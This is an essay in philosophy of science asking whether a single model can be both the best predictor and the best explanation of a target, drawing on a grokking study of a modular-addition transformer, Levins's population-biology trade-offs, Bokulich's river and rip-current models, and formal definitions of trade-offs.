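# Can One Model Both Predict an AI System's Behaviour and Explain Its Mechanism?

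## What the claim says

Scientists study most systems through models, which are representations of a real thing, called the target. A model can be an equation, a simulation, a diagram or a statistical fit. Researchers use some models to predict what a target will do and others to explain how it works. Some philosophers of science think that the model that best predicts a target is often not the one that best explains it, even though a correct account of how something works might be expected to predict its behaviour. On their view, a science therefore needs several models of the same target. This view developed in ecology and the earth sciences. AI systems are an unusual test case because researchers can read every number inside them and can copy and rerun them at will.

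### One network and three models of it

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a very small, single-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Transformers are the type of neural network behind today's language systems. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with hours numbered 0 to 112. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible input pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through that data it could also add the remaining pairs.

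The network computes with numbers called weights and activations. The weights are adjusted during training and then stay fixed; the layer sizes that Nanda and colleagues give imply about 226,000 of them. The activations are intermediate results, computed afresh for each pair of inputs. They pass through a stage called attention, which combines information about the two inputs, and then through 512 units called neurons. The network finally computes a score for each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the answer with the highest score.

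The first model of this target is the rule "output a + b modulo 113". For behavioural prediction, which means stating in advance what outputs a system will give for stated inputs, the rule is correct on all 12,769 pairs. The network's average loss on the unseen pairs (a penalty that grows as the right answer gets less probable) was $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$. A single wrong answer among those roughly 8,900 pairs would have made the average about 300 times larger, so there were none, and the network had already learned the training pairs.

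It explains very little, because it tells a reader what task the network performs but not how. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe this as a common motive for looking inside networks, since many algorithms can solve the same task and success at it does not show which one the network uses.

The second model is the full list of weights, together with the instructions for combining them. Anyone with a computer can run it and obtain all 113 scores for every pair exactly, about 1.4 million numbers in total. It also covers cases where the rule fails. Early in training the network got most unseen pairs wrong, and the weights from that time would reproduce each mistake. It is harder to say what the list explains. It contains every step, but nobody could learn how the network adds by reading its 226,000 numbers, nearly eighteen times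 as many as the 12,769 answers in a plain table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this as the general condition of research on neural networks, in which researchers know the weights and architecture completely but do not understand the system. The list may not even be a model, since the philosopher of science Alisa Bokulich has argued that models are by definition incomplete. I will treat it as the limiting case.

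The third model is an account in sines and cosines, which Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights. It has three steps.

1. The network turns each input number $a$ into an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and represents it by its sine and cosine. It relies on five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), so that each number becomes a position on five circles. A full turn brings the position back to its start, which is how the remainder modulo 113 comes about without any division.
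2. Attention and the neurons combine the two inputs by the school identities $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$ and $\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$.
3. For each candidate answer $c$ the last matrices compute $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$ and add up the results. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

With one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, barely less than the right answer. Using five widens the gap, because the waves line up only at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

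A sum of five such cosines, with five fitted coefficients, accounts for 95% of the variance in the 1.4 million scores. The formula's loss on the unseen pairs is $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$, again too low for it to have made a single error. Because the formula depends only on $a+b-c$, it must be right about the training pairs too, so all three models predict the answers equally well.

The three models differ in what they can predict about an intervention, which changes one part of a system, such as an activation, to see what else changes. The rule has no internal parts, so it can't predict an intervention's effect. The weights give an exact prediction, but only after someone enters the change and runs the computation. A person can use the third model to work out beforehand that the network should fail without its five frequencies and manage without the others. Nanda and colleagues tested both predictions.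 Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss markedly, while removing everything outside the five cut it by 70%. The third model also identifies ten directions in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When the researchers deleted those ten, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from blind guessing among 113 answers.

These results are strong, but the falling loss doesn't by itself show that the stand-in matches the network. Loss measures success at addition, so a stand-in that adds better than the network differs from it in that respect. The account is also incomplete, because 79 of the 512 neurons don't closely follow a simple formula in one frequency. For each of the other 433, such a formula explains over 85% of the variance.

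Timing was harder to predict. Networks trained on this task show grokking, in which they answer the training pairs perfectly and the rest badly for thousands of passes, then abruptly improve on the rest. Nanda and colleagues looked back through the training run and found that the trigonometric mechanism took shape between about passes 1,400 and 9,400, while loss on the unseen pairs stayed flat. This explains the abrupt improvement in hindsight, but they acknowledge that they had no way to predict when it would happen. Their measures also depend on knowing which five frequencies the finished network uses. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reports that such measures are still typically retrospective, and that researchers have demonstrated them most completely for grokking. It also reports that Varma and colleagues explained grokking as competition between a memorising and a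 generalising part of the network, and used that explanation to predict two new effects, which they then observed.

### What makes a model explanatory

A mechanistic explanation describes how a system's parts, their activities and their organisation produce its behaviour. The philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan hold that a model explains only if it describes such a mechanism. *Models and Explanation* (Bokulich, 2017) quotes in full Kaplan's version of this requirement, called mechanism-model-mapping, or 3M. Under 3M, a model explains a phenomenon to the extent that its variables correspond to identifiable components, activities and organisational features of the mechanism responsible, and its mathematics corresponds to the causal relations among those components. Craver and Kaplan call a model that fails this test phenomenological, though it may still be useful for prediction.

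The rule for modular addition is phenomenological in this sense. The third model largely meets the requirement, since its terms correspond to something in the network. For each of the ten directions, a single term of the form $\cos w_k(a+b)$ or $\sin w_k(a+b)$ accounts for between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' contribution. The interventions provide evidence about the causal half of the requirement. The list of weights meets the requirement trivially, since it leaves out no part of the network.

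Philosophers of modelling distinguish dynamical fidelity, which is how closely a model's outputs match its target's, from representational fidelity, which is how closely its structure matches the target's causal structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make nearly the same distinction for neural networks. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it implies at each layer match the network's activations. The weights are fully faithful in both senses, whereas the rule is only behaviourally faithful.

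That last fact is a problem for the claim because it shows that one model can have both kinds of fidelity. Whether the best predictor and the best explanation can still differ depends on what an explanation needs besides fidelity. Kaplan thinks it highly plausible that a more accurate and detailed model explains better. By that standard, the full list of weights is both the best predictor and the best explanation of the addition network, so the claim is false for that network.

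Bokulich rejects the standard. She asks whether the mechanism in the model is the one at work in the world, however abstractly the model describes it, and whether we can use the model to work out what would have happened had things been different. The weights pass the second test, since we can use them to answer any such question, one run at a time. But Collin Rice, whose account she discusses, thinks an explanation should also show which changes make no difference. The third model shows this by stating that only five frequencies matter, while the bare list of weights does not show it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reach a similar preference for a different reason. They tie understanding to compression, which means restating many observations in a shorter form from which they can be recovered. On either view, the five cosines explain better than the 226,000 weights, so the claim could be true.

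### How strong a claim

The claim could mean that no single model is *best* at both tasks or that none is *adequate* for both. The difference matters because a model can come second at both prediction and explanation and still be good enough at each for its users. In *Reducing Model Complexity for Explanation and Prediction* (2007), the geomorphologist Brad Murray recommends building landscape models from large-scale variables and interactions instead of the smaller, faster processes beneath them, and holds that this approach "facilitates both goals". The approach can yield different models, some simpler and some more accurate, so he does not show that one model is best at both. He does give some reason to doubt that the two goals conflict so strongly that no model can serve both.

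The claim may also hold only in practice, because of limits on what modellers can measure, compute or understand, or it may hold in principle, even for an investigator without those limits. It may hold for all targets or only for some, so it may not apply to a new kind of target.

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, states a modest version of the claim. He writes that it "cannot be done" to maximise generality, realism and precision together in "manageable" models that serve the "overlapping but not identical" goals of understanding, predicting and modifying nature. His claim concerns population biology and is largely about practice, since he objects that nobody could measure a complete model's parameters, solve its equations or make sense of the solution. The trade-off he describes is among three properties of models, so a further step is needed to connect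 it to prediction and explanation. *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006) defends the article and takes its central concern to be justifying the use of multiple, idealised models.

Bokulich (2013), in *Explanatory Models Versus Predictive Models*, directly contrasts prediction and explanation. She writes that the two merits are "often in tension with each other and cannot be simultaneously maximized", and that scientists may respond with a division of cognitive labour, using one model to explain a phenomenon and another to predict it. This too is the "not best" version of the claim, and "often" limits it to some targets. It is less clear whether she means it in practice or in principle. She argues partly that the most detailed simulations of rivers are too complex to give much insight, which sounds like a limit on readers. But if explaining well means isolating what a behaviour depends on,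 better computers or readers would not make a fuller simulation a better explanation.

Ronald Giere, who worked in the same tradition, held that a model can be better or worse for a purpose but never best overall. This view is compatible with the claim but does not establish it, since one model might be best for two purposes.

The addition network disproves the boldest version of the claim, that no model of any target is adequate for both tasks. Five cosines predict every answer and give a fair account of how the network reaches it. The modest version is harder to judge, even for a network this small. If "behaviour" means the answers, the third model ties for first place as a predictor, and anyone who also ranks it first as an explanation has found one model that is best at both. If "behaviour" means the scores, the weights predict better, and the same person should conclude that the claim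 holds. We can infer little from this about larger networks. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to analyse one algorithm on one task, and they expect larger networks to use more and bigger circuits (groups of parts that jointly do a job).

Every version of the claim must also restrict what counts as one model. Otherwise a critic could combine the list of weights and the trigonometric account in one document and call it the best model for both tasks. But users would still predict with the weights and explain with the trigonometric account, which is the division of labour Bokulich describes.

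No one seems to have explicitly made the claim about AI systems. Williams and colleagues come closest with a view they call explanatory pluralism. They doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts, and suggest that different decompositions may suit different aims, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. But they do not argue that the best predictor of a network must differ from its best explanation, and they consider a sharp contrast between behavioural and mechanistic approaches misleading, because behavioural data help researchers find mechanisms. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, do contrast predictive accuracy with explanation and apply a later version of the mapping requirement, but they treat the AI system as the model and human language as the target. The claim about AI systems is therefore borrowed from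 ecology and the earth sciences, and whether it holds for them depends on whether the arguments made in those fields rely on anything that networks lack.

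## Levins's argument from ecology

When Richard Levins wrote his 1966 article, population genetics and population ecology were merging. Population geneticists studied one species at a time, usually assumed a constant environment, and described a population by the frequency of each genotype (combination of gene variants). Population ecologists studied several species at once, tracking population densities and the ages and physical condition of individuals, but they treated each species as genetically uniform and so left out evolution. Keeping the fields separate made sense only if evolution was much slower than changes in population size. Levins saw growing evidence that the two happen on comparable timescales, so biologists would have to study them together.

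### The brute-force model

Levins first argues against the obvious approach, which he calls naive, of building a model that copies the whole complex system one-to-one. He guesses that this would take perhaps 100 simultaneous partial differential equations, which describe how quantities change along several dimensions, such as time and age. Biologists would measure hundreds of parameters, solve the equations and compare the results with nature. He gives three reasons why this won't work.

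1. There are too many parameters. Biologists had only vaguely defined some of them, and many would take a lifetime each to measure.
2. Nobody can solve the equations with pen and paper, and they exceed the capacity of even good computers.
3. Even a solution would consist of quotients of sums of products of parameters, which "would have no meaning for us".

The first two reasons count against the brute-force model as a predictor, since it gives no predictions without measurements or solutions. The third counts against it only as an explanation, and would still apply if someone overcame the other two. Levins's brute-force model therefore fails at both prediction and explanation, so it isn't an example of a model that predicts well but explains badly.

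Computers have improved enormously since 1966, but the measurement problem remains. Lopez and Erez (2026), in *Mathematical modeling and intuition in microbiology*, observe that biological systems have far more mechanistic degrees of freedom than anyone can feasibly measure. Walmsley, in *The strategy of model building in climate science*, argues that Levins's objections also apply to state-of-the-art climate models, which need unattainable data and are constrained by the limits of computation. On Levins's third reason, the philosopher James Justus writes that models of this kind often "frustrate rather than enhance understanding", because a model that is hard to manage is also hard to comprehend.

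Biologists therefore have to simplify, and Levins argues that the right simplification depends on the question. The founders of population genetics assumed a constant environment, though they knew that environments vary. They were asking whether weak natural selection could account for evolutionary change. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effect lies between the effects of those two constant values, so adding the variation would have complicated the model without changing the answer. The assumption became a mistake once biologists began to ask how varying environments affect a population.

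### Three merits and three strategies

Levins thinks nobody can maximise generality, realism and precision together, but he left these terms undefined in 1966. Answering two critics in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) called a model more realistic the more closely its assumptions correspond to the processes under study, at the level of abstraction of the study. He described precision as a degree of specification. A diagram of what flows where is less precise than an equation with symbols for its coefficients, which is less precise than the same equation with numbers. He added that a general claim in science may hold only for "most" tropical forests, whereas a mathematical generalisation must hold for every case.

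In the 1966 article Levins describes three strategies, each of which gives up one merit.

Many fishery biologists gave up generality. They kept only the parameters that matter for the short-term behaviour of the organism they studied, measured those fairly accurately, and solved the equations by computer. This gave them precise, testable predictions for one situation.

Physicists who moved into population biology tended to give up realism. They used the predator-prey equations that go back to Vito Volterra, which in their simplest form, with $x$ prey and $y$ predators, are

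$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax - bxy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = cxy - dy.$$

In these equations, prey multiply at the same rate $a$ however crowded they are, kills turn into new predators without delay, and hunger does not change how predators hunt. The physicists knew these assumptions were false, but they hoped that, as with frictionless planes and perfect gases in physics, the errors would partly cancel and the remaining mismatch with nature would show which complications to add.

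Levins and the ecologist Robert MacArthur gave up precision. Their models, often graphs, specify only that one quantity rises with another, or that a curve bends outwards rather than inwards. The predictions are therefore imprecise too, for example that some quantity is larger in tropical than in temperate species. Levins accepted this because he cared about qualitative results in the long run, and thought quantitative ones mattered only for testing hypotheses.

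Precision in this sense differs from predictive accuracy. Volterra's equations give exact numbers that may be far from the truth, while one of Levins's inequalities may be correct even though it is vague.

### Robust theorems

When a model includes assumptions known to be false, its results may come from those simplifications rather than from the biology in it. Levins proposes studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models agree, he calls the result a robust theorem. The article's best-known phrase, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", refers to this agreement.

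Levins's example is the claim that a species in an uncertain environment will evolve a broad niche (the range of conditions in which it does well) and tend towards polymorphism (several distinct forms in one population). The first of his three models has two environments. Suppose, with invented figures, that one form of an insect multiplies by 2 in wet conditions and by 0.2 in dry ones, and that a second form does the reverse. Suppose also that no single form does well in both, and that conditions are wet 60% of the time.

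- If wet and dry patches lie side by side and every insect meets both, growth per generation is the average $pW_1 + (1-p)W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the growth factors in the two environments and $p$ is the share of the first. Wet specialists grow by a factor of 1.28, an equal mixture of the two forms by only 1.1, so specialising wins.
- If whole generations are wet or dry, growth multiplies from one to the next and the typical factor is $W_1^{\,p}W_2^{\,1-p}$. Wet specialists now get about 0.80 and dwindle by a fifth per generation. The equal mixture gets 1.1 in wet and dry generations alike, and keeps growing.

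The second model has a continuous range of environments and a species with a fixed total of fitness to spread over them. When the environment varies over time, the optimum is to spread fitness in proportion to how often each environment occurs, so a more variable environment again produces a broader niche. Both models describe what would be best for the population and leave out heredity. Levins therefore adds a third, with one gene in two variants, in which the rules of inheritance limit the mixtures a population can reach. In this model too, enough variation over time favours polymorphism.

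He contrasts this with a fragile result, that species with a high rate of increase $r$ have smaller average populations. It follows from the standard logistic equation $dx/dt = rx(K-x)/K$, where $K$ is the population the environment can support. But in that equation a high $r$ also makes a population shrink faster when it exceeds $K$, which is an unintended effect of how $r$ is defined. Adding a term $-px$ for predators from outside reverses the result, because the population then settles at $K(1 - p/r)$, which is larger when $r$ is larger.

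In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober (1993) objected that if every model in a set is false, their agreement does not make the shared result true. Levins replied that this treats each model as an undivided whole. He divides each model into a core $C$, which all the models share, and a part $V_i$ that differs between them. If $C$ implies the result when combined with each admissible $V_i$, then $C$ alone implies the result. If the models cover a wide range of the admissible alternatives but not all of them, the conclusion weakens to "$C$ usually implies it", which he thinks is dull mathematics but may be good biology.

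The reply works, but it supports a smaller claim than the phrase about lies suggests. Agreement among the models shows what follows from the core but doesn't show whether the core is true. Levins accepts this, and says that biologists use observation both to choose the core and to test what follows from it. The philosopher Michael Weisberg defends him along the same lines in *Forty years of 'the strategy'*, where he treats robustness analysis as a tool to use alongside empirical confirmation rather than in place of it.

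### Sufficient parameters and clusters of models

Modellers can also replace many of the brute-force model's thousand or so variables with a few higher-level quantities through which those variables act. Levins calls these quantities sufficient parameters, by analogy with a sufficient statistic, which keeps all of a sample's information about some unknown quantity. For example, all the physiological interactions among an animal's genes enter population genetics only as "fitness". In the niche example, variation over time, patchy habitat and low productivity have similar effects because each makes the environment more uncertain, so "uncertainty" can stand in for all three.

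This makes the model usable but loses information. Many lower-level states give the same value of the parameter, so nobody can infer the state from the value. A biologist who knows only that an environment is uncertain can't tell whether it is variable, patchy or unproductive. Levins lists this as one of three kinds of imprecision in general models. Such models also omit factors whose effects are small or rare, and are vague about the exact form of mathematical functions.

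Some sufficient parameters are also partly a matter of choice. Levins gives two formulas for niche breadth $B$, $\log B = -\sum p \log p$ and $1/B = \sum p^2$, where $p$ is the share of a species found in each habitat or collection. He applied both to fruit flies caught in Puerto Rico. *Drosophila melanogaster* has a broader niche than a species he labels X6 under the first formula (14.4 against 13.9), but a narrower one under the second (10.5 against 12.0). He says that neither is the "true" measure, and that the choice between them should depend on convenience and success in generating predictions.

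Because general models lose information in these ways, Levins calls them necessary but not sufficient for understanding nature. He thinks a satisfactory theory is usually a cluster of models, related in three ways. *Alternative* models treat the same phenomena under different simplifications, as the three niche models do, and together yield robust theorems. *Complementary* models deal with different aspects of one problem. *Nested* models sit at different levels, and a lower one explains the sufficient parameters that the next one up takes as given. For example, a model of how patchy habitat creates uncertainty sits below a model of how uncertainty affects niches.

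Nested models restore some of the information that a sufficient parameter discards. They also complicate the division between prediction and explanation, because here each of several models provides part of the explanation.

### The dispute over the trade-off

Orzack and Sober also attacked the claim that the three merits conflict. They proposed definitions: one model is more general than another if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it takes account of more independent variables known to have an effect. They then compared two equations for the growth of a population $N$:

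$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{dN}{dt} = rN + \alpha N^2.$$

The second equation adds an effect of crowding. It covers every population that the first covers, since setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the first equation, and it includes one more variable. By these definitions it is both more general and more realistic, and its predictions are just as exact once someone supplies the numbers. Generality, realism and precision therefore need not conflict.

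Levins answered that he had never denied this. He had claimed that modellers can't *maximise* all three merits. It would be absurd, he said, to claim that they can never *increase* all three together, since anyone could make a model worse in all three respects and then undo the changes. He pictures the possible models as a region on a graph, with one merit on each axis. A poor model near the origin can improve on both. The joint improvements shrink as it nears the region's boundary, where one merit can increase only if the other decreases. The exception is a rectangular region, because its far corner is best on both axes. Levins says that anyone who thinks population biology is like the rectangular case bears the burden of proof.

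He also disputes the example. Zero is just another number in mathematics, but a biologist who adds a factor has to look for it, measure it and perhaps exclude it by experiment, and a population without predators does not have a special kind of predation. Extra detail can even make a model less realistic. A model in which plants need "nutrients" is realistic, but replacing that word with zinc and magnesium makes the model misleading because it omits nitrogen and phosphorus.

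Levins is right about the difference between maximising and increasing, and the two growth equations don't refute him. But he offers little positive argument that the region has the shape he needs. He says the claim had seemed obvious to the point of triviality, and he puts the burden of proof on the other side. In his reply he also says that a model's realism depends on the investigator's question, so nobody can rank models "as such" for realism. In that case the "realism" axis has no fixed scale. The graph can still work once someone has fixed the question, but then the trade-off has to be shown separately for each question.

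The philosopher Jay Odenbaugh defends Levins in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2003). He argues that the trade-off comes from the practical difficulty severely limited investigators have in modelling complex systems, and not just from the formal properties of equations. A formal counterexample therefore doesn't refute the claim. This seems the best reading of Levins's article, because his first complaint there is that measuring things takes too long. But if the trade-off comes from the limits of investigators, it should weaken wherever those limits do, and it may not hold for a target that is easy to measure.

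Even if the trade-off is real, it does not by itself justify using many models. If no model can have every merit, a modeller must choose among merits, but a fishery manager who wants only precise forecasts for one fishery needs only one model. Scientists need many models only if they have several aims that call for different merits. In *The “Structure” of the “Strategy”*, the philosopher Michael Goldsby distinguishes two ways in which Levins's trade-off was meant to justify using multiple models, and argues that a trade-off between generality and precision cannot support one of them. Matthewson and Weisberg (2009) had defended that trade-off formally in *The structure of tradeoffs in model building*.

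### Bokulich's division of labour

Bokulich describes a trade-off between two aims, quantitative predictive accuracy and explanatory insight, rather than among generality, realism and precision. She says she is not claiming that the trade-off is necessary, only that geomorphologists (scientists who study how landforms change) do in fact tend to use different models for the two aims, and that there are plausible reasons why. This is more cautious than her abstract, where she rules out maximising both at once.

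Her first case is the braided river, which splits into many shifting, interwoven channels. In 1994, Brad Murray and Chris Paola published a simple model of braiding that divides the riverbed into a grid of cells and moves water and sediment from cell to cell by a few rules. The crucial rule is that sediment flow rises more than proportionally with water flow. Suppose it rises with the square of water flow. Where two equal streams merge, the water doubles but can carry four times as much sediment as either stream could alone, so it scours the bed. Where a stream splits into two equal halves, they can together carry only half as much sediment as before, so the rest settles and builds up bars. The model produces realistic braiding under any set of rules and parameters that keeps this relation. Murray and Paola concluded that braiding needs only sediment moving along the bed and water free to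 spread sideways.

Critics called the rules a gross simplification that neglects most of the physics of rivers. A rival model, DELFT3D, is designed to solve the Navier-Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, in three dimensions, and includes wind and waves. Murray himself thought it was probably the best tool available for prediction, but Bokulich finds simulations of this kind too complex to give much insight.

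The second case is the flash rip, a current that suddenly runs out to sea at up to a metre per second, lasts some tens of minutes and drowns swimmers. Channels in the seabed cause other rip currents but not flash rips. In 2001 Murray and a colleague, Reydellet, proposed that flash rips come from a feedback in which a weak seaward flow lowers the waves locally, the slope of the water surface then speeds the flow up, and water drains in from both sides to feed it. Their grid model produced narrow, widely spaced rips, although they had not deliberately built in either feature.

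If scientists shouldn't judge such models by their numerical accuracy, they need another way to reject them. Murray held that a poor numerical match would not warrant rejecting the basic hypotheses of a highly simplified model, and a modeller could abuse that view to keep any favourite idea. A good match is also weak evidence. The rip-current model reproduced the spacing, speed, width and duration of real rips, but its builders gave this little weight because they had tuned two parameters whose values no independent measurement had fixed. The underlying problem is that many different settings of a model can fit the same data, which hydrologists call equifinality.

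Bokulich's answer has two steps, both using robustness analysis. Modellers first vary the parameters and the details of the rules to check that the phenomenon comes from the proposed mechanism and not from an arbitrary choice. Orzack and Sober accept this kind of check within a single model as useful, though not a sure sign of truth. The modellers then look for qualitative predictions that hold across all the variations, and test them in the field. The rip-current model predicted that rips would become rarer as the heights of incoming waves became more variable, and rarer and weaker on steeper beaches. Video from Torrey Pines Beach near San Diego showed the first trend, and a comparison with two steeper beaches in southern California, on days with similar waves, showed the second.

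This is a real test of the mechanism, since the opposite trends would have counted against it, but it is a small one. Someone guessing the direction of each trend would get both right one time in four, and the second trend is based on only three beaches. The result is stronger evidence because rival models of rip currents predict trends that conflict with the observations. Bokulich describes no comparable field test for the river model, so the evidence for its mechanism is weaker.

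Under this test, the division of labour is between two kinds of prediction. The explanatory model predicts how a phenomenon changes with conditions, while the simulation predicts the numbers for a particular river or beach. Levins's inequalities were predictions of the first kind. The claim that the best predictor is not the best explanation therefore depends on which predictions are meant, since the simple model may do well at predicting the direction of a change.

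Bokulich's simulations also differ from Levins's brute-force model in that they can be run, and they predict better than the simple models do. Levins's first two objections therefore no longer rule out the detailed model, and Bokulich's case depends on something like his third. Paola gave a version of that objection based on human limits when he remarked that computers keep getting faster while human intelligence does not. Bokulich's other version is that inessential detail makes an explanation worse for any reader. This would apply to any target, including one that scientists could measure completely.

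Her argument also depends on detail improving prediction, which it does not always do. Levins noted that very large models of ecosystems, epidemics and the world economy had not made conspicuously more precise predictions than simpler ones, partly because extra parameters can make the outcome more sensitive to errors in each one. Murray reports that rules fitted to large-scale observations give accurate large-scale behaviour more reliably than rules for much smaller processes.

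Lopez and Erez, writing about microbiology, say that prediction and intuition may compete as goals, because accurate prediction often requires many links between model and data, and having many links hides what matters. They compare this with navigation software, which uses machine learning to predict traffic remarkably well without explaining it. But they also describe work by Terence Hwa and colleagues, whose models of cell growth use a few coarse quantities, such as the ratio of RNA to protein in a cell. Those models made useful quantitative predictions about bacterial metabolism and showed biologists that growth can be independent of many molecular details.

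## Three kinds of trade-off and which one the claim needs

Levins pointed out in reply to Orzack and Sober that two merits can rise together for a while and still never both reach their maximum in the same model. Saying that two merits "trade off" can therefore mean quite different things. In their paper defending the trade-off between generality and precision, Matthewson and Weisberg defined several of these meanings, which differ in how severe the limit is. The claim about prediction and explanation depends on only one of them.

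### The definitions

The mildest relation is *simple attenuation*, in which raising one merit makes another harder to achieve but rules nothing out. The other three relations each make something impossible. To write them in symbols, let $M$ be a finite set of models of one target, and let $p(m)$ and $e(m)$ be the scores of model $m$ as a predictor and as an explanation.

- In a *strict trade-off*, any gain in one merit brings a loss in the other. For all $m$ and $n$ in $M$, if $p(m) > p(n)$ then $e(m) < e(n)$, and if $e(m) > e(n)$ then $p(m) < p(n)$.
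- In an *increase trade-off*, no change of model raises both merits, though one may rise while the other stays level. No $m$ and $n$ in $M$ have both $p(m) > p(n)$ and $e(m) > e(n)$.
- In a *Levins trade-off*, no model has both merits at their maximum. No $m$ in $M$ has both $p(m) = \max p$ and $e(m) = \max e$.

Simple attenuation concerns effort, so a list of scores can't show it. One way to write it is to let $c(p, e)$ be the least effort that yields a model with scores $p$ and $e$. Attenuation then means that, for $p' > p$ and $e' > e$,

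$$c(p', e') - c(p', e) > c(p, e') - c(p, e).$$

In words, the same improvement in explanation costs more in a model that already predicts well.

A strict trade-off entails an increase trade-off, because two merits can't both rise if a gain in either one lowers the other. It also entails a Levins trade-off, unless every model in the set has the same scores. An increase trade-off entails a Levins trade-off if some model scores below the maximum on both merits, since a model with both maximum scores would then beat it on both. Without that condition, the entailment fails. For example, in a set containing only (0.7, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.9), neither model beats the other on both merits, but the second has the maximum score on each. None of these entailments holds in reverse, and simple attenuation entails none of the three trade-offs, because enough effort might still produce a model with both maximum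 scores.

The table uses invented scores to show that one kind of trade-off can exist without another. Each pair gives a model's predictive score and then its explanatory score, and each row adds one model to the set in the row above.

| Set of models | Strict | Increase | Levins |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3), (0.7, 0.6), (0.4, 0.9) | yes | yes | yes |
| plus (0.7, 0.9) | no | yes | yes |
| plus (0.8, 0.95) | no | no | yes |
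| plus (0.9, 0.95) | no | no | no |

In the opening set, every improvement in prediction lowers explanation. Adding the model (0.7, 0.9) ends the strict trade-off, because it predicts as well as (0.7, 0.6) and explains better. Adding (0.8, 0.95) ends the increase trade-off, because it beats (0.7, 0.9) on both scores, but the best predictor, with a prediction score of 0.9, still explains badly. Only (0.9, 0.95) has the top score on both.

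The claim that the best predictor of a target is not its best explanation is a Levins trade-off between $p$ and $e$. Bokulich's statement that the two merits cannot both reach their maximum has the same form. A strict trade-off is much stronger than the claim needs, and the addition network already rules one out for predicting the network's answers. The rule "add modulo 113" and the account in sines and cosines give the same correct answers, but the account in sines and cosines explains more. Simple attenuation is too weak, because it allows one model to be best at both.

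A Levins trade-off depends on which models are in the set, and a single new model can end it, as the table's last row shows. Bokulich's cases from geomorphology are therefore evidence only about the models geomorphologists have built so far. If the claim is meant to hold in principle, $M$ has to contain every possible model of the target, and no survey of existing models covers that.

The definition also uses only the order of the scores, so any new scale that ranks the models in the same order leaves all three trade-offs unchanged. This is convenient because nobody has a unit for explanatory quality. But it also means that a Levins trade-off may be too small to matter. If the model added in the last row had scored (0.9, 0.94), the trade-off would have remained, even though the best predictor's explanation score would have been within 0.01 of the highest.

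### A proof for precision and generality

Matthewson and Weisberg proved their result about precision and generality from their definitions of the two, without appealing to investigators' limits. They define precision as how finely a model's description specifies its parameters, and generality as how many targets the description fits. They distinguish generality over actual targets from generality over possible ones.

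The core of the argument is that a more precise description fits a smaller set of possible targets. Take the growth equation $dN/dt = rN$, and suppose that one description gives $r$ a range of 0.1 to 0.5 while a more precise one gives it a range of 0.2 to 0.3. Every population that fits the precise description also fits the vague one, but a possible population with $r = 0.4$ fits only the vague one. The same happens with any narrower range inside a wider one, so the trade-off is strict for possible targets.

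For actual targets, there is only an increase trade-off. There may be no real population with an $r$ outside the range from 0.2 to 0.3, in which case the sharper description covers as many real populations as the wider one. It can't cover more, because any population in the narrower range is also in the wider one.

The argument applies only when one description's range lies inside the other's. When the ranges don't overlap, the more precise description may well fit more real populations, as when one puts $r$ between 0.2 and 0.3 and the other puts it between 5 and 10. Within that restriction the argument is sound, and it changes what the two growth equations that Orzack and Sober used against Levins show. The equation without a crowding term is the equation with one, but with $\alpha$ fixed at zero. By Matthewson and Weisberg's definition, fixing $\alpha$ makes the equation more precise and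 less general, so the pair illustrates the trade-off between precision and generality.

### Is there a proof for the two kinds of fidelity?

No such proof seems to exist for dynamical and representational fidelity, and there is reason to doubt that a general one could. Precision and generality conflict because narrowing the range of cases a description admits raises precision and tends to lower generality. No similar shared factor creates a conflict between how well a model's outputs match the target and how well its structure does. If a target is deterministic, a model that copies all its parts and interactions and starts from the same state will also give the same outputs. The list of weights is such a copy of the addition network. Wherever the available models include such a copy, there is no Levins trade-off between the two kinds of fidelity.

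Matthewson and Weisberg themselves remark that some biomedical models need both. Doctors who want to know what happens when a drug blocks one enzyme need a model that contains the enzyme and gives accurate outputs.

The two merits can still conflict in models that fall short of a full copy. The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) points out in *Model Evaluation* that a model may predict well because all its errors are small or because larger errors mostly cancel out. Suppose, with invented figures, that two tributaries carry 10 and 6 units of water into a river, and a model puts them at 12 and 4, which gives the correct total of 16. If a hydrologist corrects only the first figure, the model becomes more faithful but its total falls to 14. Correcting the second figure as well brings the total back to 16. The conflict arises partway through improving the model and doesn't limit how well a better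 model can do on both merits together.

A proof that prediction and explanation conflict would therefore have to rely on a requirement of explanation other than fidelity. One candidate is Bokulich's point that inessential detail makes an explanation worse. Suppose that some details of a target shift its outputs slightly without affecting the pattern that scientists want to explain. Then the most exact predictor must include details that the best explanation must omit, so no model can be both. This argument has the same structure as the one about precision and generality, since adding detail increases one merit and reduces the other. But it depends on its premise about explanation, which Kaplan would reject.

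### Best and good enough

A Levins trade-off doesn't by itself show that scientists need separate models for prediction and explanation, since one model may be good enough for both.

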